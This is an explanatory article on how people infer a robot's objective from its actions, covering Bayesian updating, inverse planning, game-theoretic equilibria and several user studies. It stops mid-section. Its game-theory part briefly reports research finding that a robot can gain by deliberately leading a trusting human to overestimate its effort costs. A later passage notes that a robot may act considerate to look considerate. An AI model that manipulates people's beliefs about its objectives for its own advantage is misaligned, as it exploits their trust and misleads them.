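# How uncertainty about a robot's objective shapes what people infer from its actions

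## What it means to be uncertain about a robot's objective

People who share a kitchen, a road or a factory floor with a robot often do not know exactly what its designers built it to achieve, so they infer what they can from its actions. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives a household example. A person setting the table sends a robot to the kitchen for two plates, and it comes back with one. The person has to work out why. Its objective may heavily penalize carrying several plates at once, its gripper may hold only one, or it may have made a mistake and would bring two on another try.

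A person's next move depends on what they think the robot is trying to do. The robot's next move depends on this too if its software predicts how people will react, so the subject concerns engineers as well as psychologists. Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that people change their behavior in response to a machine, so its designer has to anticipate how they will interpret it.

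### Reward functions and beliefs

A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions. The robots in this literature choose actions that maximize their total reward, and a robot "wants" something only in the sense that its reward function scores it highly.

In Losey and Sadigh's version of the plate example, the robot's reward goes up by 1 for each plate on the table at the end and down by θu² for the effort of bringing u plates at once. Bringing one plate therefore subtracts θ, and bringing two together subtracts 4θ. Here θ (theta) is the objective parameter, the number or list of numbers that determines what is rewarded. The human may know that the reward is plates minus effort without knowing how heavily effort counts.

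If we ignore what the human carries, a single trip with u plates is worth u − θu². If θ is 0.2, one plate is worth 0.8 and two are worth 1.2, so the robot should bring two. If θ is 0.5, one plate is worth 0.5 and two are worth nothing, so it should bring one. Because robots that differ only in θ can behave differently, an observer can learn about θ by watching.

Three probabilities describe the learning. The prior, P(θ), is the human's probability distribution over θ before seeing the robot act. The likelihood, P(a | θ), is how probable the human thinks action a would be if the robot had a given θ. The posterior, P(θ | a), is the human's distribution over θ after seeing the action. Bayes' rule connects them:

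P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / P(a)

The human multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the likelihood of the action under that θ, then divides each product by P(a) so that the results add up to one. P(a) is the overall probability of the action, summed over every θ the human considers possible. If the robot acts again, the posterior from the first action becomes the prior for the second.

Suppose the person thinks θ is either 0.2 or 0.5, with even odds. If they are sure that the robot always takes its best action, seeing it bring one plate tells them that θ is 0.5, because a robot with θ = 0.2 would never bring just one. Most models allow for mistakes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses a standard formula, the softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power β × (value of the action). A high β (beta)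 describes an agent that nearly always picks the best action, and a β of zero describes one that picks at random. If the robot can bring zero, one or two plates and β = 10, bringing one has a likelihood of about 0.02 under θ = 0.2 and 0.99 under θ = 0.5, so the person ends up 98% sure that θ is 0.5. With the same prior and the same single plate but β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.34 and 0.45, and the person is only 57% sure.

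What the human infers depends heavily on the likelihood, which is the human's belief about how the robot would act under each possible objective, and that belief can be wrong. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, define the likelihood from the human's perspective and allow it to differ between people. A trusting observer assumes that the robot acts as if the human already knew its objective, and so never acts to influence beliefs. If the robot brought one plate because of the impression this would make, the trusting observer can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

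In all of this, the human is the uncertain party. In the plate example, the robot has the information and the human learns. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied the opposite arrangement in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the human knows the reward function and the robot does not. The robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward, so the human has a reason to teach it.

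### What it wants, what it can do, how well it chooses

An observer who is uncertain about a robot may not know its objective (θ), its capability (which actions it can take) or its reliability (β, how dependably it picks the better action). Losey and Sadigh's account of the plates shifts between objective and capability. In one passage the person infers that the robot assigns a high cost to carrying several plates, and in others that it cannot carry more.

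Any of the three can explain the single plate. The table below uses illustrative numbers to extend the calculation above to four possible robots, for a person who starts by giving each a one-in-four chance.

| Robot | θ | Most it can carry | β | Chance it brings one plate | Belief after one such trip | Belief after two such trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, able and reliable | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
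| Reluctant | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 0.99 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Unable | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 42.6% | 47.8% |
| Unreliable | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 14.5% | 5.5% |

If the robot brings only one plate on its first trip, the person can all but rule out a robot that is willing, able and reliable. A second trip with one plate is strong evidence against the unreliable robot, since a robot that errs at random should sometimes bring two. The reluctant robot and the unable robot remain almost equally likely because they behave almost identically in this task. To tell them apart, the person needs a different test, such as handing over plates so light that carrying them takes almost no effort. The reluctant robot would then bring two, while the robot whose gripper holds only one plate would still bring one.

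"Cannot" and "does not want to" look alike for a general reason. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) showed that, in game theory, an action that is unavailable to a player is equivalent to one that is available but always brings that player an extremely low payoff, because the player never uses it in either case. This lets a theorist treat ignorance of a player's abilities as ignorance of the player's payoffs. But the equivalence holds only within a single game with fixed payoffs. The light plates change the payoffs, so the two explanations no longer predict the same behavior. The difference always mattered to the person in the kitchen, who would fix an inability with a new gripper but a wrong objective with a new reward function.

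Sagheb and colleagues study a case where only the robot's capability is in doubt. A human and a robot arm build a block tower together, and both know that the aim is a tall tower that stays up. The human does not know whether the robot is "capable", able to reach any block, or "confused", limited to the nearer and smaller ones. Strictly speaking, the human is not uncertain about the robot's objective. The same mathematics applies, with capability in place of θ, but anyone who applies a result about hidden capability to hidden goals should note the difference.

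### Explaining behavior by assuming a rational agent

To infer someone's goal from their actions with Bayes' rule, an observer needs some idea of how goals produce actions. The usual assumption is that agents choose sensible means to their ends. Baker and colleagues trace this assumption to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in the 1980s that people expect an agent to pursue its desires efficiently, given its beliefs. In 1995 the psychologist György Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants use a simpler version, relating an action to a goal and the physical surroundings without attributing beliefs to the agent. Liu and Spelke (2016) summarize evidence that by age five, children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan for the greatest benefit, but they note that the origins of this ability are still an open question.

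In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) turned the idea into a computation, which their 2009 paper developed under the name inverse planning. Inverse planning infers which goals would have made the observed actions a good plan. It uses Bayes' rule, and the likelihood comes from a planning model, which works out the actions that would achieve a given goal.

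Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically toward a goal she has had all along, which the model represents with a low β. She may have changed her mind about where to go, which it represents with a goal that can change at any step with some small probability. Or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one, which it represents with a subgoal on the way to a final destination. An observer who allows for only one fixed goal has to attribute the whole detour to noise. Much of the robotics literature makes that restriction. Losey and Sadigh treat θ as a constant, and Sagheb and colleagues keep the robot's capability fixed throughout an interaction. These models don't cover a robot that receives new instructions halfway through a task.

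Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem of inferring a goal from actions ill-posed because many goals fit the same path. The observer needs strong prior knowledge to choose among them.

Inverse planning is a claim about how observers reason, so it does not require people to be rational. Ho and Griffiths say the assumption of rationality is false as a description of human choice, citing the work that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, but people could still interpret each other as roughly rational and be wrong fairly often. With robots, the assumption is in one way safer, since many robots really do maximize an explicit function, but it is also riskier, because an untrained observer may have little idea what options the robot had or what its mistakes look like. Losey and Sadigh cite Baker and colleagues for the premise that people assume robots are rational. The participants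 in that research, however, judged animated figures, which the experimenters introduced as members of an alien species. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people interpret robots the same way.

### Types and equilibria

So far the human has only watched the robot act. In the kitchen, both can carry plates, and the best choice for each depends on what the other does, so the situation is a game in the technical sense.

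The basic solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is the best response to the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe it as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced theirs at once. Losey and Sadigh use the Nash equilibrium for the case where the human already knows θ.

When the human does not know θ, the robot's best action depends on what the human believes about θ. But what the human should conclude from that action depends on what the robot's software predicts the human will believe, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by introducing types. A type is any fixed fact about a player that the others cannot see, such as an objective, a capability, or even what that player knows. Before play begins, an imaginary lottery assigns each player a type. Every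 player knows the odds of the lottery but sees only their own result. This turns ignorance about the rules of the game into ignorance about one earlier chance event, which game theorists already knew how to handle. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies this with the familiar reinforcement learning step of treating an unknown fixed parameter as a part of the world's state that the learner cannot observe.

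A Bayesian equilibrium is the matching solution concept. Each player does as well as possible given their beliefs about the other's type and the strategy that each type would follow. With only the robot's type hidden, there are two conditions:

- For every type t, the robot's strategy maximizes the robot's reward, given the human's strategy.
- The human's strategy maximizes Σ b(t) × (the human's reward when the robot is type t and acts as type t would), where b(t) is the human's current probability for type t and the sum runs over all types.

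In the block tower example, the human's best choice depends on how likely they think the robot is to be capable. Suppose that a large block from the human leads to a tower of height 4 if the robot is capable and a collapse, height 0, if it is confused, while a small block leads to height 2 in either case. The large block then gives an average height of 4 × b(capable), where b(capable) is the probability the human assigns to the robot being capable, so the human should choose it only if that probability is above one half. If the robot's earlier actions move the probability past one half, they change the human's choice, and a robot that plans ahead can take this into account.

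When play lasts several rounds, the human also has to update b after each of the robot's actions. In a full Bayesian equilibrium, the likelihood for that update comes from the robot's equilibrium strategy, including any part meant to influence the human. A person who reasons this way is a strategic observer. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from the standard theory by letting the human's likelihood be whatever a particular person uses.

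The rewards matter as much as the beliefs. Under shared reward, the human and robot receive the same payoff, as in the tower example, but they may not have the same knowledge. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which uses shared reward, the robot knows the payoff table from the start, while the human may have a mistaken version. The plate example has mixed motives because both players want plates on the table, but each prefers the other to carry them. A robot in that position can gain if the human overestimates θ, and Losey and Sadigh find cases where its best policy is to cause that overestimate.

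Equilibrium analysis relies on strong assumptions about the human. In Harsanyi's basic model everyone knows the same prior, although he later extended the theory to players whose beliefs could not come from a common prior. Some games have several equilibria, and Losey and Sadigh assume that the human and robot settle on the same one. Holt and Roth report that players in laboratory games often do not follow equilibrium strategies at first, even in games where they soon learn to with experience, and that in other games equilibrium remains a poor predictor throughout. The theory has the least support in first encounters, such as a person's first interaction with an unfamiliar robot.

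## How people infer an objective from a robot's behavior

A self-driving car has to move into the right lane before a turn, so it brakes suddenly and merges behind another car. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety far above speed will expect this, but a newcomer may be frightened. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why people benefit from understanding a robot's objective, which they mostly have to learn by watching what the robot does.

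Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a high reward. In the inverse problem, the learner is usually a machine that watches a person. Huang and colleagues swapped the roles and compared several accounts of how a person might infer a machine's reward function by watching it.

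They write the reward as a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = θ₁ × φ₁(ξ) + θ₂ × φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ (xi) is a trajectory, the robot's whole path over time. Each φ (phi) is a feature, a measurable property of the trajectory such as how sharply the car accelerates, and each θ (theta) is the weight on a feature. The observer knows which features matter but not their weights.

Even a perfect observer can't learn everything about θ this way. Doubling every weight leaves the best trajectory unchanged, so behavior reveals only the ratios between weights. Many situations reveal little even about the ratios. On an empty highway, for example, a car drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane no matter how it weighs speed against distance from other cars.

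### Exact and noisy observers

The strictest likelihood assumes that the robot always does the best thing possible and that the observer can tell what the best thing is:

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if no other trajectory earns more reward under θ, and 0 otherwise

An exact observer of this kind rules out every θ under which the robot could have done better. The remaining values of θ keep their relative odds from the prior.

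*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses some reward for every action it takes and an additional amount for going through mud. If the robot takes two extra actions to get around a patch of mud, an observer who reasons exactly concludes that the mud penalty is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. This rules out a mud penalty equal to 1.9 actions, but not one equal to 2.1 or 20.

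The noisy alternative is the softmax from the kitchen example, which can also be written in terms of the reward that the robot gave up:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−β × reward lost)

The reward lost is the gap, under θ, between the best available trajectory and the one the robot took. The likelihood falls exponentially as this gap grows but never reaches zero. Engineers use this formula when a machine learns from human demonstrators, because people make mistakes. Huang and colleagues point out that it also fits the reverse case, where the robot is flawless but the observer can't judge precisely which trajectory is best.

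The illustrative numbers in the table show how the choice of likelihood affects the observer's conclusion. The observer starts by treating four possible penalties for mud as equally likely, considers only two routes (through the mud or around it), and sees the robot take the two-action detour.

| Cost of mud, in actions | Exact observer | Noisy observer, β = 5 | Noisy observer, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
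| 1 | 0% | under 1% | 11% |
| 1.9 | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 42% | 39% |

The exact observer and the β = 5 observer disagree most about a cost of 1.9, where the detour wastes only a tenth of an action. The disagreement has lasting effects because once the probability of a θ drops to zero, it stays there whatever the robot does next. An exact observer may therefore rule out the true θ after a single slip by the robot.

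### The driving experiment

Huang and colleagues doubted that people perform exact inference, because people can't reliably distinguish a perfect trajectory from one that is very slightly worse. They modeled a family of approximate observers that differ in how they measure the difference between the observed trajectory and the best trajectory for a candidate θ, and in how they respond to that difference.

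They used three measures:

- Reward distance is the reward lost, as in the noisy model above.
- Euclidean distance is the average physical gap between the two trajectories, moment by moment.
- Strategy distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same broad strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car, and infinite if they don't.

With deterministic updating, the observer keeps a θ if the difference is below some threshold and drops it otherwise. With probabilistic updating, the probability of a θ falls exponentially as the difference grows. The two kinds of updating and three distances give six combinations but only five distinct models, because both kinds of updating give the same result when every distance is either zero or infinite. The standard noisy observer combines probabilistic updating with reward distance.

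The robot was a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle, and the researchers generated 21,216 starting situations. In some, the car had to choose between two strategies: whether to merge ahead of the other vehicle or behind it, whether to follow a vehicle in front or pass it, or whether to speed up in front of a tailgater or change lanes. In the rest, it could reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle. The reward function had five features: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The researchers set the weights so that the car wasn't especially cautious about keeping its distance.

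The study tested the models indirectly, through teaching. For each model, a program picked up to ten driving examples that would best teach the true θ to an observer who fit that model. Each participant watched one model's examples, then faced six new situations, choosing which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style in each and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. A right answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus the rating. If people learned more from the examples chosen for one model, that model was presumably closer to how they reason.

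The exact model produced a single example. In that situation, every wrong θ would have led to a trajectory at least slightly different from the one shown, so an exact observer would need no more examples.

The researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 161, excluding those who couldn't name the car's two possible goals at the end. The best results came from deterministic updating with Euclidean distance, which models an observer who keeps any θ whose best trajectory is similar to the one they saw. People taught with this model's examples scored significantly higher than people taught with the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it barely correlated with performance across the conditions (r = 0.03).

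The result is weaker than it looks from the p-value, because Huang and colleagues selected the winner from five models after seeing the scores, and most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. They also set the thresholds by a rule of thumb instead of fitting them to human judgments. Reward distance did worst of the distances compared, though the difference between distances fell short of significance (p = 0.07). This is interesting because the standard noisy observer depends on reward distance. People may have been judging whether two trajectories looked alike rather than calculating the difference in reward.

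A follow-up compared the best model's examples with randomly chosen ones. Another 28 people, after exclusions, watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations. People who saw the best model's examples scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Those who saw the exact model's single example seemed to score lower than the random group.

When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that people did well on a test if they had already seen the car use the strategy that the test called for. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than people who had seen neither. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle but never behind one tended to think it would always merge ahead. The researchers counted the examples of the relevant strategy that people had seen or, if there were none, counted the examples of the opposite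 strategy as a negative number. This count correlated strongly with test performance (r = 0.83).

None of the observer models predicts this mistake. In the models, an observer who sees a car merge ahead when the gap is large learns something about how the car trades speed against distance, and the same trade-off may lead it to merge behind when the gap is small. The participants seem to have learned a habit ("this car cuts in") rather than a trade-off. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may copy the behavior without inferring a reward, may have other features in mind, or may first guess the strategy and then the details of the path.

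The correlation of 0.83 probably overstates the support for the idea, since the researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern. They then tested the idea on 53 new participants. Adding examples of the missing strategies to the best model's selection produced significantly higher scores than random examples did (p = 0.049), but showing one random example of each strategy, without using an observer model to choose them, did not (p = 0.159). The experiment also involved only one car with one θ, so it can't show whether people would make the same mistake about a more cautious car.

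### What people expected the robot to do

An exact observer compares the robot's trajectory with every alternative. As a shortcut, the standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning compares it only with the paths the robot would have followed if it had taken one different action at some point and then continued as well as possible. Lee and colleagues thought people were unlikely to make these comparisons. Some of the alternatives make no sense as plans. For example, the robot might go around the mud at first and drive through it later, which would not be optimal under any reward function in their delivery task.

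In their account, people compare what the robot did with what they expected it to do. Philosophers and psychologists call such an imagined alternative a counterfactual. A person who currently believes the weights are θ′ expects the path that is best under θ′. If the robot takes another path, the person infers that the true weights θ must satisfy

θ · φ(observed path) ≥ θ · φ(expected path)

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results. In other words, the path that the robot took must be at least as good, by the robot's own standards, as the one the person had in mind. If the two paths are the same, the inequality is always true and the person learns nothing from the comparison.

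In the mud example, someone who has seen the two-action detour knows that the robot's reward function penalizes mud, but not by how much. If the detour in a new layout would take four extra actions, they may expect the robot to go around again. It goes straight through, because the penalty for mud is only three times the penalty for an action. From this surprise, the observer learns an upper limit on the penalty for mud, having learned a lower limit from the first trip.

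Lee and colleagues tested whether people learn more from demonstrations chosen to contradict their expectations. They recruited 216 people online and excluded four. Each participant saw five to seven demonstrations for each of three simple robots. The researchers told participants the reward features but not their weights, and used abstract shapes and colors so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about mud or skateboards. For about half the participants, a program chose the demonstrations by simulating what a person would expect. For the rest, it used the one-action alternatives. Participants then predicted each robot's best path in six new layouts.

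Demonstrations chosen to be surprising made people less accurate on easy tests (83% correct versus 90%) and more accurate on hard ones (44% versus 37%). The improvement on hard tests is tentative because it only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and the overall difference was not significant. Participants who saw the surprising demonstrations also reported more mental effort.

Each group's full set of demonstrations narrowed the possible weights by the same amount, so an exact observer would have learned equally much from any set. Yet the choice of demonstrations affected what the human participants could later predict. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early surprises may have been too far from people's expectations to absorb.

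Their measure of test difficulty gives better support for modeling people's beliefs. They rated a test as hard if few of the reward functions a participant might still consider possible would produce the right answer. To calculate this, they assumed only that participants had learned whether each feature was good or bad. Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and they were less confident on the harder tests.

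It is less clear whether people consciously think about alternatives. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) looked at the explanations people expect robots to give for their actions. Most of the human-like explanations mentioned what the robot perceived, desired or thought, and only two explanations in the data set named another action the robot could have taken. However, people may consider alternatives without mentioning them, and explaining an action is a different task from predicting the next one.

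*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) later replaced exact inference as the model of the learner. Exact inference could not handle well a person who saw a demonstration and then failed a test on the same point, because it implied that the person already knew the answer. The new model tracks many candidate sets of weights. After each demonstration or test answer, it treats the candidates that fit the evidence equally and makes the others exponentially less likely the further they are from fitting. If the evidence conflicts too badly, the program resets its estimate of what the person believes.

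An experiment with 204 people, after exclusions, compared three groups. The first saw only demonstrations, the second also took tests and got feedback, and the third also got extra demonstrations and repeated tests on whatever they had misunderstood. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot would lose by following the participant's predicted path instead of the best one. Average regret was 43% lower in the third group than in the first (0.24 versus 0.42), although the typical participant in each group had the same total number of demonstrations and tests. Most of the improvement was on the harder of the two tasks. People in the third group didn't report understanding the robot any better than the others did, so how well people felt they understood the robot was a poor guide to how well they could predict it. The third group received tests, feedback and extra help together, so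 it's unclear from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the better model of their beliefs.

### Robots that are still learning

In all these experiments the robot already knew how to do its task, but many robots learn by trial and error. An exact observer watching an early attempt would infer a badly wrong θ, because the robot's mistakes aren't the best behavior under its true θ. A noisy observer could attribute the mistakes to a low β, but would then need to raise its estimate of β as the robot improved.

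In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing nine people, who thought aloud while watching a computer character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Four themes recurred in their comments: the character's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. One participant inferred that the character was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward function contained nothing about safety.

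In the main study, 34 participants watched two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One was a cleaning robot in a room with fragile furniture, and the other was a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. Participants answered questions on all four themes, which produced 816 responses. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned followed its actual progress.

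Early on, people often said that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings. By the last clip, such comments had almost disappeared. Participants were therefore attributing changes in the robot's behavior to changes in what it knew, which a model with fixed θ and β cannot represent. A likelihood for a learning robot would need to depend on its current knowledge as well as its objective.

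People also inferred goals that the robot arm didn't have, even though the researchers had described the reward structure to them beforehand. The arm earned reward for getting the box closer to the target and a large bonus for delivering it, but some participants thought it was trying to place the medication safely for the patient. They may have got this idea from the story about a patient, not from the arm's movements. In terms of the weighted sum, they had added a feature of their own, and estimating the weights more carefully would not correct that.

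These findings have limits beyond the small sample. In the second study, the researchers asked people directly what goals and knowledge each robot had, so the answers can't show that people would have raised those topics unprompted. The researchers also didn't check whether different people would sort the answers into the same categories.

### Whether people read robots as goal-directed

Every likelihood so far depends on the observer treating the robot's actions as sensible means to some end. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that robotics researchers have rarely tested whether people do this. Their questionnaires typically ask people to choose between descriptions of a robot that mention mental states and descriptions that don't. But a pedestrian might believe that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting anyone and still not step into the road, because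 they doubt that the car will act sensibly on that desire.

People can also attribute a goal to a robot without deciding whether it has a mind. Datteri notes that we can say a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a certain temperature range without implying that it desires anything. Inverse reinforcement learning requires only that the observer think the robot's behavior serves some goal efficiently.

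Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the assumption in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*. The researchers used robots that were little more than boxes on wheels and called them "entities" in the instructions to avoid suggesting anything lifelike. In each of five experiments, 80 people watched short videos of two robots that differed in one respect and then rated both.

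In an experiment with two robots, one always stopped in the gap between the two closest blocks, while the other stopped in arbitrary places. People rated the consistent robot higher for goal-directed behavior and agency, the capacity to think and act. In another experiment, both robots reached the same line, but one took a shorter route. People rated that robot as much more efficient, somewhat more intelligent and slightly higher in agency (53 against 48 on a 100-point scale). So people notice efficient movement toward a goal, even in a machine with no face or limbs.

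People also inferred much more than the videos showed. They gave the robot that always stopped in the same kind of place higher ratings for its ability to affect its surroundings, although neither robot touched anything. Pohl and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality in someone assume that there are others. The inference may be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, since someone who already believes that these abilities usually go together should infer one from another. The ratings also don't measure what people expected the robots to do next, so Datteri's objection still applies.

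Whether people see a robot as an agent may depend on how they have interacted with it before. *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* reports two experiments with a simple toy robot. The experiments measured how much people underestimated the time between a robot's action and its result, which psychologists treat as an unconscious sign of perceiving agency. People underestimated this time when they had first played a social game with the robot.

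### How Bayesian people are

The best recent evidence for inverse planning comes from people watching human-like bodies. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that includes the body's movements, the objects around it and gravity. In the model, the probability of a plan falls exponentially with the energy it takes. This is the noisy likelihood with physical effort as the quantity to be minimized. In one experiment, 60 people judged which block structure someone was trying to build, or which action they would take to build it. The model matched people's judgments more closely than simple rules of thumb, a planning model without gravity, or OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 did.

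This seems at odds with the driving experiment, where models based on reward did worst, but the tasks were very different. Shah and colleagues asked people to choose between a few definite goals for a body much like their own, while the passengers in the simulated car had to learn how an unfamiliar machine balanced five features. Ho and Griffiths similarly observe that cognitive scientists tend to model people as inferring structured, discrete mental states from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, while engineers often work with continuous weights. It would be reasonable to trust the noisy model more when someone is inferring where a robot is going than when they are inferring how it trades speed against safety.

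The evidence is strongest against the all-or-nothing likelihood. An exact observer should have learned everything about the robot's objective from one well-chosen example of driving, but people learned very little from it. They could still be following Bayes' rule perfectly if they allow for robots that make mistakes, or for their own difficulty in judging what is best.

The driving mistakes are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Someone who updates correctly with an accurate likelihood can't expect new evidence to make their predictions worse on average, though it may in a particular case. But people who had seen only one of two opposite strategies predicted the other worse than people who had seen neither. Either their likelihood was badly wrong or they weren't inferring a reward at all. We can't tell which from the data, because the researchers scored people's predictions and never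 asked what they believed about the car's priorities.

People may also use a richer likelihood than these models do. Ho and Griffiths suggest that observers allow for the limits on other people's planning, and so interpret a poor choice as the best someone could work out in the time available. They cite experiments in which people inferred someone's preferences from both the choice and how long it took. A robot that pauses before acting could therefore reveal something its path doesn't, or mislead people if the pause comes from a slow processor.

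Observers sometimes also consider that people may act to impress others. In *Action understanding with presentational goals* (Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, 2026), participants judged both what someone was trying to do and how that person wanted to look to others. The researchers could account for these judgments with an extended version of inverse planning, in which an actor also gains from changing what others believe about them. An observer who reasons this way would treat a robot's considerate action as weaker evidence of a considerate objective if the robot had something to gain from appearing considerate.

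## How prior beliefs change what an action seems to show

Two pedestrians watch a self-driving car brake well before a crossing. They agree that a cautious car is four times as likely to do this as a hurried one, but they started with different priors. One thought the car was equally likely to be cautious or hurried, and is now 80% sure that it is cautious. The other had given it only a 10% chance of being cautious, and still thinks it is probably hurried.

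The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability of one objective divided by the probability of the other:

odds after the action = odds before the action × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the action under one objective divided by its probability under the other. For the braking car, it is 4. The first pedestrian's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. The second pedestrian's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. If the car brakes again in an independent case, the second pedestrian's odds rise to 16:9, or 64%.

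| Prior on "cautious" | After one braking | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both pedestrians reason correctly, but the first braking widens the gap between their estimates from 40 percentage points to 49. The gap then narrows to 30 points after the second braking and 11 after the third, provided these are separate cases. If the car brakes twice for the same puddle, the pedestrians learn very little from the second braking, because either kind of car would probably repeat what it had just done.

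### Objectives the observer has left out

In the last row of the table, no amount of braking changes the observer's belief, because the prior is zero and zero times any likelihood is zero. An exact observer can also get stuck at zero after a single slip by the robot, but an observer with a prior of zero starts there. People usually have such a prior because they haven't thought of the robot's actual objective, rather than because they chose to rule it out.

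An observer in this position can still become very confident. Suppose that cautious cars brake at 80% of crossings and hurried cars at 20%, and that the observer considers no other kind. This car's designers programmed it to save energy, and it brakes at 60% of crossings. After 50 crossings it has braked 30 times and driven on 20 times. The odds on "cautious" are multiplied by 4 each time the car brakes and divided by 4 each time it doesn't, so an observer who began with even odds ends up about a million to one in favor of "cautious". Neither objective predicts a rate of 60%, but the observer never notices, because Bayes' rule only compares the objectives on the list with each other.

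In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) add the hypothesis that the robot fits none of the models the human has in mind. This hypothesis gets a small prior and gives every possible behavior the same small likelihood, as if the robot acted at random. Their example is a floor manager who expects an office robot to deliver either coffee or mail. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager puts 1% on "none of these" and splits the rest between coffee and mail. The robot then takes a path that has a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 under either errand, and 1 in 50 under "none of these" because there are 50 possible paths. The manager is now 67% sure that the robot is doing something else.

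This protects the manager from false certainty but doesn't identify the robot's errand, so the manager still has to think of a new explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that even an explanation already on the list may not help if its prior is low enough. If the manager had given trash collection a prior of 1 in 10,000, and a trash-collecting robot would take this path half the time, the probability of trash collection would rise only to about 14%, leaving "none of these" as the most likely explanation.

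### Several objectives, one action

When two objectives make an action equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the action doesn't change the odds between them. Which one an observer thinks is more likely then depends only on the prior. This was true of the robot that was reluctant to carry two plates and the robot that was unable to.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight leaves a robot's behavior unchanged, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that so does adding the same amount to the reward for every situation. They also note that an observer who assumes only that the robot acts optimally can never rule out that it gets the same reward whatever it does, since every action would then be optimal. In practice, an observer who assumes the robot chooses by a softmax can rule this out, because the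 softmax predicts that an indifferent robot would act at random.

The ambiguity that matters comes from watching the robot in too few situations, as with the car on the empty highway. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely redesign the robot's surroundings can remove all of it with a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments. A pedestrian can't redesign the car's surroundings and sees the car only at the crossings it happens to reach.

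Until a more revealing situation arises, people's predictions depend on their priors, and no prior is neutral. Lee and colleagues assume that a person who knows nothing about a robot's objective has a uniform prior over the possible reward weights. They scale each list of weights to a length of one, so the list is equally likely to point in any direction. Someone else might instead have a uniform prior over the penalty for mud, from the equivalent of 0 actions to 10. Suppose that both people reason exactly and have seen the two-action detour, so they know that the penalty is at least two actions. The robot then comes to a patch of mud that would take four extra actions to avoid. The person with the uniform prior over directions gives a 47% chance that the robot will drive through the mud, and the person with the uniform prior over penalties gives 25%.

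More observations of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data even when the data are unlimited. The paper adds that this ambiguity often doesn't matter, because all the remaining reward functions may lead to the same result in a given application. For example, if every detour on the robot's route takes two actions, the robot will avoid mud whether crossing it is as bad as taking three actions or five.

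### The average belief does not move

A robot can't shift the average belief of an observer whose prior and likelihood are both correct. Take the observer's posterior for some θ after each possible action, weight it by how often that action occurs, and add up the results:

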